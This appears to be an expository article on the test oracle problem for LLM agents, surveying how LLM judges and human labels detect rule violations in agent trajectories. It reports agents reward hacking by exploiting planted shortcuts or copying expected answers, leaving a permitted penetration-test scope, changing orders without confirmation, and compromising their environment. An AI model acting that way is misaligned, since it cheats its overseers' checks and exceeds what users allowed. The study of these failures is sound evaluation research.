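# The test oracle problem when checking open-ended agent behaviour against specifications

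## What a test oracle is, and why agent conduct is hard to judge

A test oracle is any procedure or person that decides whether a system's observed behaviour is correct. William Howden introduced the term in software testing in 1978. A test runs a program on an input, and the oracle decides whether the result passes or fails. The oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining a trustworthy oracle. Tools have generated test inputs automatically for decades, but a person or procedure still has to decide which results are wrong.

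The same problem arises for AI agents. An agent here is a large language model (LLM) connected to tools such as a web browser or a shop's order database. It works towards a goal over many steps, choosing each action based on what earlier ones returned. The people who deploy an agent usually write a specification of how it should behave, often in ordinary language. Each rule in the specification about what the agent must or must not do is a behavioural constraint. Deciding whether the agent kept such a rule often takes judgment, which may come from a human reviewer, a second language model working from written criteria, or both.

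### Oracles in software testing

Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by the kind of oracle they dealt with. Specified oracles (317 publications) judge a program against a formal specification, such as a logical condition that must hold whenever a given line of code runs. Derived oracles (245) use some other artefact, such as the program's documentation or an earlier version of it. Implicit oracles (76) require no knowledge of what the program is for, since a crash or a memory leak is nearly always a fault. The remaining 56 publications cover cases where no automatic oracle exists and a human tester has to check the output. Much of that work tries to reduce the tester's effort by using fewer and shorter test cases or inputs that a person can recognise at a glance.

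*On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) drew attention to programs that people write to find an answer they do not know. Diligence cannot supply the missing oracle, so testers fall back on partial oracles. For example, someone who cannot multiply 1.465732 by 2.74312 in their head can still reject 7,000,000 as the product. Testers can also use a pseudo-oracle, a second version of the program that a different team writes independently. If the two versions give different outputs, at least one is wrong.

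Cem Kaner, a teacher of software testing, argues in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* that no tool can reliably tell a tester whether a program passed. He describes real oracles as heuristics, decision rules that help but sometimes mislead. They can lead the tester to pass a program that did something wrong (a miss) or fail one that behaved properly (a false alarm). Kaner, crediting Doug Hoffman, says both errors are unavoidable because nobody can write down the complete state a system should be in after a test. A program that adds 2 and 2 and returns 4 satisfies the obvious check, but something is still broken if it took ten hours or sent an unauthorised email along the way.

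Barr and colleagues formalise these ideas by treating an oracle D as a partial function from a sequence of inputs and observations to true (acceptable) or false. Because the function is partial, D may give no verdict on some sequences. They compare D with a ground truth G that always gives the right answer. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. An unsound oracle therefore produces misses, and an incomplete one produces false alarms. G serves mostly to define these terms, since nobody has access to it outside trivial cases.

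The same survey defines a probabilistic oracle, whose answer can vary from one run to the next. If such an oracle is right noticeably more than half the time, running it enough times makes the majority answer as reliable as needed. LLM judges also vary between runs, but this result applies to them only on cases where they meet that condition. If a judge tends to get a case wrong, running it more times makes the majority answer more consistently wrong.

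Language models have been used both to write oracles and to serve as oracles themselves. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies of oracles for ordinary software. In 65, the model generates something that another mechanism then checks, typically an assertion that runs along with the program. In 16, the model itself is the judge, and in two it validates an oracle from elsewhere. The review excludes research in which a language model is the system under test, so its counts do not describe how agents are judged.

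One of its distinctions does carry over. Mughal and Bilal separate an oracle's mechanism, which is how it reaches a verdict, from its source of authority, which is what one would cite to defend that verdict. "LLM as a judge" describes only the mechanism. The judge's authority may come from a written specification, from criteria that a person supplied for the occasion, or only from what the model learned in training. Mughal and Bilal also found that researchers seldom test these oracles by planting faults in a program to see whether the oracle catches them. Only 13 of the 83 studies did so.

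### An order for a kettle

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent under the rule "do not change an order without the customer's explicit confirmation". A customer who has ordered a blue kettle asks whether they could have a red one instead. The agent takes six steps.

| Step | What the agent does | What it observes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the order | One blue kettle, £38, not yet dispatched |
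| 2 | Checks the stock of the red model | Available at £41, delivery on Thursday instead of Tuesday |
| 3 | Gives the customer the new price and date and asks whether to go ahead | A reply that Thursday is fine, with a question about whether the red kettle is the same size |
| 4 | Looks up both product pages | Both kettles hold 1.7 litres |
| 5 | Changes the order to the red kettle | Change accepted, £3 charged to the card on file |
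| 6 | Reports that the sizes match and that the order is now for the red kettle | A message of thanks |

A trajectory is a record like this one, which lists the agent's actions in order and what it observed after each. A verdict is the oracle's decision about a trajectory, such as violation, no violation or undecidable. Here the verdict depends on step 5, and people could reasonably disagree about it. The customer proposed the swap, heard the terms and accepted the new delivery date. But the customer did not comment on the price, and the agent went ahead just after the customer had asked a question whose answer might have mattered.

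The case is invented, but a similar rule appears in τ-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks. Its policy requires agents to obtain the user's confirmation before they change anything in the database. None of the 26 tools available to the agents records an approval, so permission exists only as prose in the conversation. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a search of 1,980 recorded τ-bench trajectories for wording in a user's message that explicitly grants permission before a change. The search found such wording in 52.5% of the trajectories. Since 88.7% contain a change of some kind, about 36% contain one with no such wording before it. The actual violation rate may differ, because some of those users will have agreed in words that the search did not recognise, and some of the phrases it did recognise may have referred to something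 else. Identifying these cases requires reading the conversations.

A rule that requires "explicit confirmation" might mean a yes to the question the agent asked, or any reply that a sensible shop assistant would take for a yes. Barr and colleagues remark that documents written for human readers are often partial and ambiguous, and most agent specifications are written for human readers. The shop could remove the doubt by making customers press a button. A deterministic check, which is a program that decides a condition by fixed rules without judgment, would then be enough. Without the button, a judge has to supply the missing definition. The rule still requires a confirmation, but the judge's own understanding of "explicit confirmation" determines whether "Thursday is fine" counts as one.

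Developers cannot avoid this problem by listing every acceptable conversation in advance. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls correctness in agents "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same request can lead to many different acceptable runs, so there is no single expected output to compare against. There is also little research on how to write better requirements for agents. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 355 papers across five stages of development and found that testing had the largest share of contributions and requirements the smallest.

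A judge may need a fact that the record lacks. Suppose two people share the shop account, and the one who ordered the kettle is not the one writing. If "the customer" means the buyer, any confirmation in this conversation came from someone without the standing to give it. The trajectory shows only a login, so neither closer reading nor a more capable judge will help. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies the agent's side of this problem, where compliance depends on facts that the agent could not see.

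The call at step 5 is an ordinary use of an ordinary tool, and whether it is right depends on what the customer wrote after step 3. An oracle that inspects one call at a time would not flag it. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of about 60,000 pairs of policies and trajectories, notes that violations often appear only as actions combine over a long run.

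A program can check some of these relations. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the sequence of tool calls and blocks the first one that breaks a rule irreparably. It relies on rules called safety properties, where every violation happens at an identifiable point and nothing later can undo it. The kettle rule is one of these. If the customer had not confirmed by step 5, the thanks at step 6 came too late to count. The monitor could enforce the order "confirmation, then change" without judgment if it could recognise a confirmation, but the confirmation is a sentence in English. The confirmation also has to match the content of the change. If the agent had added express delivery for another £5 at step 5, even an emphatic yes at step 3 would have covered only part of the change.

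It is useful to distinguish these difficulties because they need different fixes. Rewriting the rule addresses vague wording, and keeping a fuller log addresses missing facts. When the problem lies in how steps relate to each other, the judge needs to see the whole trajectory. A better judge would probably be most of the solution only in this last case.

### From actions to a verdict on the whole run

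Testers of ordinary programs usually judge an output. For agents, as Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) write in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, the unit of behaviour is the trajectory. A convenient notation comes from a study of AI agents that carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a client's systems to find their weak points. The client sets a scope, and anything outside it is off limits. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeBench*, write the trajectory as

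τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_N, o_N)

where a_k is the agent's k-th tool call and o_k is what came back. Each call receives a label y(a_k, τ, σ), which equals 1 if the call violates the rule σ and 0 if it does not. The label for the whole trajectory is the largest of these:

Y(τ, σ) = max y(a_k, τ, σ) over k = 1, …, N

So Y is 1 if any call violates the rule. Each call's label depends on the trajectory τ, which lets the formula handle relations between steps. In the kettle case, every label except that of step 5 is plainly 0, so Y equals the label of step 5, which depends on the customer's earlier message.

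Taking the maximum makes longer runs more likely to fail. If every step carried an independent 1% chance of a violation, a 40-step run would contain at least one with probability 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Huo and colleagues mention that agents fixing problems in software projects often take more than 40 steps. The oracle's false alarms accumulate in the same way. If a judge labelled each call separately, wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent ones, and made independent errors, it would flag about a third of 40-step runs that contained no violation.

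The formula leaves some choices open, and studies make them differently. Caldwell and colleagues count a call as soon as the agent issues it, even if the target returns an error. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only executed actions, not proposed or blocked ones. If a safeguard had stopped the kettle agent at step 5, the first convention could still find a violation, but the second could not. The second study also sets a rule for actions its judge could not resolve. It classes a trajectory as unsafe if it contains an established violation, even if other actions are unresolved, but excludes from the calculation any trajectory with an unresolved action and no established violation. This is defensible, but it means that the reported rate describes the runs that were easier to judge.

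A deeper limit is that per-action labels cannot record what the agent should have done but did not, because a missing action has no place in the sequence a₁ to a_N. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, call such omissions unfulfilled obligations. In one of their examples, an agent added a "remember me" feature to a web application but never wrote the check that rejects expired sessions. Every action it took was permissible, but the result was insecure. Among coding runs by the model GLM-5.3 that passed their functional tests, they report unfulfilled obligations in 56.92% and forbidden actions in 30.00%. Another language model assigned those labels, so the exact split is somewhat uncertain. A per-action scheme needs an addition to cover such omissions, for example one further label that the judge assigns when the agent stops.

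### What the final state leaves out

An agent's tools act on databases and files, so the oracle that takes the least effort is one that inspects their final state. The evaluator in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, compares the database with the required result, which catches missing updates, duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. However, 30 cases also need a written criterion for the agent's final response, because the database cannot show whether the response had a required property.

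A check that uses only the final database cannot reliably judge whether an agent followed a rule about the path, because different paths can produce the same database. If the customer in a second kettle run answers "yes, please switch it" at step 3, the database still ends up with one red kettle at £41, exactly as in the first run. The check must therefore give both runs the same verdict, so if the first run is a violation, the check is wrong about one of them.

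Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, illustrate the gap with a run from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. A customer with seven flight reservations asked an agent to find the conflicts and cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two, and the benchmark gave it a perfect score of 1.0 based on the final database and the closing message. The paper's tool, which extracts rules from the agent's instructions and has LLM judges check the trajectory against them, found four messages that combined a tool call with text to the customer, which the instructions forbid. It also found that the agent never looked up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. Both faults are small, and the second departs from a plan the tool had predicted rather than a rule the airline had written.

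More serious cases appear in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which examines airline runs by OpenAI's GPT-5 that achieved the right outcome but apparently broke policy on the way. A case-by-case analysis of 32 such runs confirmed violations in 30. Among other things, the agents had offered compensation that the policy did not allow and misstated the cancellation rules. The analysis covered only runs already under suspicion, so it can help measure false alarms but not how many violations went unnoticed.

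One remedy is to record task success and boundary violations separately. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) does this, and counts a run as a "clean success" only if the agent finished the task without crossing an authorisation boundary. Eight models attempted 648 tasks up to four times each. At least one attempt was a clean success for 86.18% of the tasks analysed, but on the average task only 33.70% of attempts were. So a compliant route usually existed, but agents often failed to complete it.

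In special cases, a final-state check can prove a violation. Caldwell and colleagues built 30 tasks in which the agent can reach a secret string only by leaving the permitted scope. An agent that submits the string has broken the rule, so no judge is needed. Failing to submit it doesn't prove compliance, because the agent may have left the scope without finding the string, or found it and not submitted it. Across eight models, the mechanical check established violations in 4.4% to 32.2% of the runs with a stated scope, and an LLM judge that read the remaining trajectories flagged 331 more.

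### Measuring a judge that makes mistakes

If every oracle for such rules is fallible, the useful question is how often it errs and in which direction. Take a violation as the "positive" finding, as in a medical test. A false positive is then a compliant trajectory that the judge flags, Kaner's false alarm. A false negative is a real violation that the judge clears, Kaner's miss. Two rates summarise them:

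- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of real violations that the judge flags.
- Specificity is the share of compliant trajectories that the judge clears.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is the more familiar measure, but it is a poor guide when violations are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 trajectories contain violations. Judge A clears all 100 without reading them, while Judge B flags 4 of the 5 violations but also wrongly flags 10 of the 95 compliant trajectories. Judge A is 95% accurate and Judge B is 89% accurate, even though Judge A catches no violations.

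| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 89% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% |
| Specificity | 100% | 89.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.38 |

Judge A is worthless despite its higher accuracy. Judge B is useful, but only 4 of its 14 flags are real, so someone has to go through the 10 false alarms as well.

Cohen's kappa, in the last row, measures agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the chance agreement,

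κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

For Judge A, p_o is 0.95. p_e is the product of the two raters' clearing rates plus the product of their flagging rates. In the true labels, 95% of items are clear and 5% are flagged, while Judge A clears everything, so p_e = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Because p_o equals p_e, kappa is zero. For Judge B, p_o is 0.89 and p_e is 0.824, so kappa is 0.066 / 0.176, or about 0.38. In Mughal and Bilal's review, two of the reviewers independently decided which of 385 records to keep. They agreed on 90.4%, less than Judge A's 95%, but their kappa was 0.79.

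Kappa can mislead too, because it depends on how common violations are. With the same recall and specificity, Judge B's kappa would rise from 0.38 to about 0.69 on a set where half of the trajectories are violations. A kappa from a test set with many violations is therefore a poor guide to how the judge will perform on everyday traffic, where violations may be scarce. Recall and specificity are safer to generalise from, though they can also shift if the violations in the new setting are subtler.

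All of these measures also assume that somebody knows which 5 of the 100 trajectories are violations. In the kettle case nobody does, at least until the shop decides what it meant by "explicit". Researchers usually use human labels in place of the missing ground truth, so a judge's recall is the share of human-labelled violations that it flags.

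## Studies that compare LLM judges with human labels

The most common way to test an LLM judge is to compare its labels with human ones. People label a sample of trajectories, the judge labels the same sample without seeing their answers, and researchers count how often the two match. A single agreement figure doesn't show how many people labelled each trajectory, what happened when they disagreed, or how common violations were in the sample. The question put to the judge also matters. In many of these studies, the judge is asked whether the agent completed its task, not whether it followed a rule along the way.

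In 2025, Xing Han Lù and colleagues published AgentRewardBench, an early example of such a study for agents. It covers 1,302 trajectories of agents that browse the web. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an expert reviewed each trajectory for success, side effects and repetition, and that Lù's team compared twelve judges with those labels. The team cared most about precision, the share of a judge's approvals that are correct, because developers might use the approved runs to train new agents. They measured agreement between experts on only one subset, where agreement on success was 89.3%.

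### Judging whether the agent succeeded

Wang, Gu and colleagues applied the same design to agents that operate Android phones. Their benchmark, MobileJudgeBench, holds 931 trajectories from four agents on 289 tasks. Nine graduate students labelled the trajectories. Two to four of them independently marked each one as a success or a failure, then resolved any disagreements by discussion. About 53% of the trajectories were successes.

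The team then ran six judging methods on each of five models, giving 30 judges. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The best judge used a plain method the team had designed as a baseline, which gave Gemini 3 Flash the task, the agent's actions in order and up to 48 screenshots. The worst judge received only the final screen and a list of its interface elements. Changing the model while keeping the method shifted accuracy by 5.6 to 10.5 points. The more elaborate methods did not consistently beat the plain one.

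The best judge's accuracy of 90.9% is not directly comparable with the students' average pairwise agreement of 88.4%. The first figure is how often the judge matched the final label, while the second is how often two students gave the same label before any discussion. If the students made independent errors at equal rates, 88.4% agreement would mean that each student matched the final label about 94% of the time, which is somewhat more often than the best judge did.

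Errors of this size can reorder a leaderboard. Wang, Gu and colleagues compared 24 entries, each pairing an agent's model with a source benchmark. They ranked the entries by success rate, first using the human labels and then using each judge's labels. An entry's rank changed by up to 13 places depending on the judge.

More accurate judges generally produced rankings closer to the human one, but two judges of similar accuracy could still produce very different rankings. A judge using Qwen2.5-VL-72B was 80.1% accurate. It approved 98% of the successful runs but caught only about 60% of the failures. Another, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, was 79.0% accurate, but it caught about 93% of the failures and rejected a third of the successes. The lenient judge's estimates of success rates were off by 17 percentage points on average, yet its ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the human one (1 would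 be the identical order). The strict judge's estimates were off by 15 points, and its rank correlation was only 0.69.

Mistakes also cluster by model. The team compared five of the methods and found 48 trajectories that at least four of them got wrong with GPT-5-mini, and 78 with Qwen. Of the 48, 30 were successes that the judges rejected, while 71 of the 78 were failures that the judges accepted. In 27 of the Qwen cases, the judges had overlooked a condition in the task, for example that the agent should pick the *nearest* parking lot. Such conditions are the closest this benchmark comes to behavioural constraints, and overlooking them was one of Qwen's two most common errors. A majority vote across several prompts would not have fixed these cases, because most of the prompts gave the same wrong verdict.

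### Local checks and long logs

A judge can reach the right verdict on a run while misunderstanding much of what happened in it. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore collected 67,264 labels covering every step of agents' work on 305 computer tasks. For each step, an annotator recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible and, if so, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. A reviewer labelled the same steps before seeing the annotator's answers. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.85 for feasibility to 0.99 for the subgoal pursued, so the human labels are unusually reliable. Labelling took 5 to 20 hours per task.

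The table compares the macro-F1 scores of the reviewer and the strongest judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at its highest reasoning setting. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" answers, so a judge cannot score well by always giving the more common answer.

| Question about each step | Human reviewer | GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent pursuing? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
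| Did the step complete it? | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Did the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |

The judge nearly matched the reviewer on the first two questions but fell far behind on the others. On feasibility, it erred mostly by missing infeasible cases. People marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible, while the judge marked 5.1%. The same model marked 9.7% with reasoning switched off, so reasoning made it less likely to mark a case as infeasible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that feasibility is partly subjective, since a menu option can seem missing until someone opens the right submenu. That can explain only part of the gap, because two people judging feasibility independently agreed fairly well.

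The totals don't show much of this, including how poorly the judge recognised impossible subgoals. When the team used the judge's labels to estimate what share of its subgoals an agent had completed, the estimate was off by 7 points per task, compared with 4 for the human reviewer.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question of rule-keeping by studying coding agents that overstep what the user asked for. It uses an LLM judge for four of its eleven measures. To validate the judge, three annotators labelled 200 randomly sampled runs, and the majority decided each label. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash, which the team went on to use.

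| What the judge checks | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent read the required files and no others | 96.5% | 0.85 |
| Whether it used excessive resources | 93.5% | −0.02 |
| Whether it changed its environment unnecessarily | 92.5% | −0.01 |
| Whether it carried out the instruction | 72.0% | 0.37 |

The judge agreed well with human labels on three fairly local checks, but less well on instruction following. Do and colleagues attribute this weakness to the length of the logs. To decide whether an agent carried out an instruction, the judge has to follow every action from start to end and work out their combined effect.

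The kappas for two of the local checks are less encouraging. They are near zero, which the team correctly attributes to the scarcity of violations. On environment changes, the judge and the annotators disagreed on 15 of the 200 runs, and kappa was negative. It would have been positive if they had agreed on even one violation, so they never flagged the same run. Only two splits fit the rounded figures. Either the judge raised 14 false alarms and missed the only violation the annotators found, or it raised one false alarm and missed all 14 violations they found.

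So the judge could agree with human labels 92.5% of the time and still have a recall of zero. One of the benchmark's headline findings, that one combination of agent and model compromised its environment in 53% of system tasks, relies on the same judge. That finding may still be right, but the validation provides no evidence for it.

### The ceiling on hard cases

Human labels are slow to collect, so some researchers replace most of them with a program. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, generated 3,808 synthetic workflows, each with a reference sequence of tool calls. They worded every request in an easy, a medium and a hard version, where the harder ones were vaguer but called for the same tools. Five models attempted the requests. Six judges then scored each attempt at 0, 0.5 or 1 on four aspects: the choice of tools, their parameters, their order and whether the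 calls covered the request. A deterministic check scored the same aspects against the reference, and the team measured how closely each judge matched it. For one aspect, the match is

match = 1 − |p − ℓ|

where p is the program's score and ℓ is the judge's. Averaging over aspects and attempts gives a percentage.

Verma and colleagues report that all six judges, whatever their size, converged on a range of 77–82% on hard requests when they could not see the reference. They describe this as a ceiling set mainly by the difficulty of the task. The range is approximate, as individual results run from 69.0% to 84.6% depending on which model made the attempt.

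Under the formula, a judge that gave full marks to everything (ℓ always 1) would have a match equal to p, the agent's score. The same paper reports the agents' scores, so readers can compare the LLM judge with this baseline.

| Model that made the attempts | Score for always giving full marks | Range of the six judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% |
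| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% |

Differences of about a point may only reflect how the averages weight different kinds of workflow. Even so, the judges did no better than approving every attempt would have on Llama-3.3-70B's attempts, and barely better on Qwen3-32B's. Their advantage was larger on GPT-5.4's attempts. The prompt had told the judges to start from full marks when they had no reference. A revised prompt that told them to start from 0.5 raised agreement by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest models but by at most 1 point for the other three. The prompt therefore doesn't fully explain the results, and the judges seem to have had little ability to tell good attempts from bad ones on many hard cases.

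The program also scores more strictly than a person would. In one case, a customer asked whether a purchase looked unusual, and the agent had to assess the amount and the timing separately before combining them. The agent made the two assessments in the opposite order from the reference, which made no difference to the result. The program gave it one third for sequence because only the last call was in the expected position, while the LLM judge gave it full marks.

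To check the program, Verma and colleagues had one person review its scores on 120 hard cases. The reviewer agreed with 92.7% of the scores, though seeing them first may have encouraged agreement. The judges, which had the reference in this comparison, agreed with the human verdicts 6.9 points less on average than with the program. GPT-OSS-120B matched the human verdicts best, at 79.4%, and QwQ-32B, which had matched the program best, no longer ranked first. A judge that agrees well with a program may therefore have learned the program's strictness, which is of limited use to someone who wants a sensible person's judgment.

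### What a rank correlation leaves out

Some judges give a score instead of a verdict. Bloom, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, generates test conversations for a behaviour that a researcher describes, such as flattery of a user's delusions. A judge then scores from 1 to 10 how strongly each conversation shows the behaviour. To validate Bloom's judge, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and had 11 models score them. Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated most strongly with the human scores (Spearman correlation of 0.86), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's (0.75).

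Spearman's correlation compares only the order of the scores. Suppose a person gives six transcripts the scores 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge gives the same six 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The correlation is a perfect 1. But Bloom's main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7, which is half by the person's scores and zero by the judge's. A high rank correlation supports the claim that one transcript shows more of a behaviour than another, but it does not show that the judge and the person agree on which transcripts score at least 7.

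Gupta and colleagues were aware of this and also sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently in the low and high groups. That is reassuring for a tool that uses a threshold, but the judge's help would be most useful in cases near the threshold. The sample is also small. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.86 from 40 transcripts has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.75 to 0.92. There were only three or four transcripts per behaviour, too few to show which behaviours the judge handles badly. The team also points out that it refined the judge's prompts by looking at mistakes made by the two top-ranked models, which probably helped those models.

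### Judges that agree with each other

Running a second LLM judge costs much less than hiring people, but two judges can agree and both be wrong. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of whether agreement is a sign that both are right. It uses three machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raises an agent's score on the public test data but fails on data the agent never sees. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether each of 1,258 runs was reward hacking, meaning that the agent had inflated its score without solving the real problem. They agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.872.

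The team also collected 31 human labels through an interface that hid the judges' verdicts. They chose mostly difficult runs, especially ones where the judges disagreed. Excluding unclear cases, each judge matched the human on 19 of 25 runs. The two judges, which were models from different companies, agreed with each other on 23 runs, and their shared verdict matched the human's on 18 of those.

Because of how the team chose the sample, 18 out of 23 is not an estimate of the judges' accuracy over all 1,258 runs, which may well be higher. It does show that a second judge cannot replace a person on hard cases. One likely reason is that both judges worked from the same instructions. Agents could see the correct answers in the public test file but were forbidden to use them. The judges' instructions said that looking at these answers was not necessarily cheating, provided the agent's final solution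 did not depend on them. A reviewer who rejects that rule will disagree with both judges.

Agreement between the judges also varied with the task. Kappa fell to 0.52 on one of the three tasks, where the data were pure noise and an honest agent would report that there was nothing to find. GPT-5.4 flagged 21.0% of these runs and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 11.7%, because they differed on how far above 50% an agent's accuracy had to be to count as more than luck.

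Judges do much better when a violation is blatant. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents programming problems in a workspace where cheating was easy, for instance by copying the expected answers into the program. Seven models then judged the agents' final code. On problems with a clear specification, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors, and GPT-5 made one in 290 submissions. The benchmark also includes nine ambiguous problems, mostly ones where the tests accept only one of several valid answers. GPT-5 made four errors on the 18 submissions for these problems, and nearly all of its disputed judgments were on edge cases where either answer was reasonable.

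Only 12 of the 308 submissions were real violations, too few to distinguish between the better judges. The team fully reviewed only the submissions that a judge or another automated method had flagged, and spot-checked the rest. A judge's recorded misses are therefore mostly violations that another judge or method flagged. Cheating that every method missed is probably counted as a correct verdict for all of them.

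### Leaving out contested cases

A contested case is a trajectory on which competent reviewers give different verdicts. Including or excluding such cases can considerably change an LLM judge's measured agreement with human reviewers. The ForesightSafety-SAGE study reports 78.1% agreement between its judge and people over all comparisons, and 85.2% over those where the human reviewers agreed with each other.

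The same effect appears in the smaller samples. Prasad and colleagues report 76% agreement after removing six unclear cases, but counting those six as disagreements would lower it to 61%. In the coding study by Gabor and colleagues, GPT-5 was 99.7% accurate on the clear problems and 78% accurate on the ambiguous ones. Its pooled accuracy is 98.4% because only 6% of the problems were ambiguous. A judge that applies vaguer rules in practice will meet a larger share of ambiguous cases and be less accurate than the pooled figure suggests.

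Excluding cases on which human reviewers disagree leaves the ones where a deployer needs the LLM judge least. The exclusion can still be reasonable if reviewers differ because a rule is vague, since there may then be no correct answer for the judge to miss. A team that reports only the higher agreement figure should also report how many cases it dropped.

### Violations that people miss, and violations that are rare

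Human labels omit any violation that the labellers missed. Suppose 1,000 trajectories contain 50 violations, and the reviewers find 40 of them. Judge X flags all 50, while Judge Y flags the same 40 as the reviewers. Measured against the human labels, Judge Y gets a perfect score and Judge X appears to raise ten false alarms, although Judge X is the better judge. The problem is worst when people and judges overlook the same violations, which is plausible for long logs that tire human readers and confuse models. Discussion among reviewers helps only if at least one noticed the violation. For some runs, the secret-string tasks in ScopeBench do not depend on reviewers.

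Violations are also rare, so few studies contain enough of them to measure recall well. To estimate a recall of about 80% to within 10 points either way, researchers need roughly 60 real violations. If 1% of trajectories contain a violation, a random sample would need about 6,000 trajectories, which would take 3,000 hours to label at half an hour each. Researchers can instead oversample suspicious runs, as Prasad and colleagues did, but then they have to correct the figures for the sampling before applying them to ordinary traffic.

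A balanced test set also makes a judge's flags look more reliable than they will be in use. The best judge from Wang, Gu and colleagues caught about 85% of the failed runs and wrongly flagged about 4% of the successful ones. Since nearly half of the runs were failures, 95% of its flags were correct. If a judge with the same error rates screened 10,000 runs of which 100 contained a violation, it would flag about 85 runs with a violation and about 370 without one, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct.

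## Experiments in which the violations are known in advance

A comparison with human labels cannot reveal violations that the labellers overlooked. A known-answer test avoids this problem by establishing the correct verdict before the judge evaluates the case, so the judge's measured recall does not depend on whether a human reader would have found the violations. Software testers have long planted faults in programs for the same purpose, a practice called mutation testing.

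Researchers fix the answer in three main ways:

- They make an agent break a chosen rule and record where it did so.
- They take a good trajectory and damage a copy of it.
- They set a task whose goal the agent can reach only by breaking the rule, so that success proves a violation.

All three replace the labeller's judgment with an assumption about how the case was built, and that assumption can fail too.

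### Planted violations

Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) built *COMPLIBENCH* by planting violations in simulated customer-service dialogues. They collected guidelines from real businesses and used language models to write more. For each dialogue, they corrupted the agent's copy of the guidelines by replacing 30% of the steps in a workflow with versions that contradicted the originals. Half of the time they also replaced a conditional rule, such as one about when to transfer the customer to a person. The agent followed the corrupted copy while it talked to a simulated customer, and the judge received the original. Every turn in which the agent followed a corrupted step or rule counts as a violation, so nobody had to label the dialogues by hand. The benchmark has 318 dialogues set in healthcare, insurance and air travel, with an average of 3.7 violations each.

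The ranges below cover the three industries.

| Judge | Planted violations flagged | Dialogues with every turn right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 49–57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82–90% | 21–39% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| GPT-4o | 51–57% | 11–18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26–32% | 1–2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on similar dialogues | 87–89% | 39–51% |

The last column is a strict measure because the judge must also name the guideline that governs each turn. In one recorded error, GPT-5 correctly judged a polite goodbye to be compliant but linked it to the wrong guideline. The score for compliant turns has the same requirement, so the main results do not show how often the judge flagged compliant turns as violations.

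The team reviewed 256 planted violations that GPT-5 had missed. In 180 of them, the judge had matched the turn to the wrong guideline, usually because the forbidden behaviour looked like a legitimate step from elsewhere in the workflow. In another 41, it accepted a substitute for what the rule required, such as continuing the conversation instead of transferring the customer.

Some of these misses may be labelling errors. Yang and colleagues kept a corrupted rule only if one LLM judge saw a real change in the agent's behaviour and a second did not see a violation. This makes the violations harder to detect than a natural mix, so recall on ordinary violations is probably higher. But a corrupted rule that does not break the original would also pass both tests. They told the model that wrote the corrupted rules to avoid such cases, but their classification of GPT-5's errors has no category for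 a wrong label.

A planted violation can also change how later turns should be judged. In one dialogue, the agent promised to send an upload link to "this call channel", although the guideline specified the customer's selected contact channel. GPT-5 flagged the turn, but the benchmark counts it as compliant because an earlier corrupted step included an announcement that all links would go through the call. Someone who had only the original guidelines, as the judge did, could reasonably agree with GPT-5.

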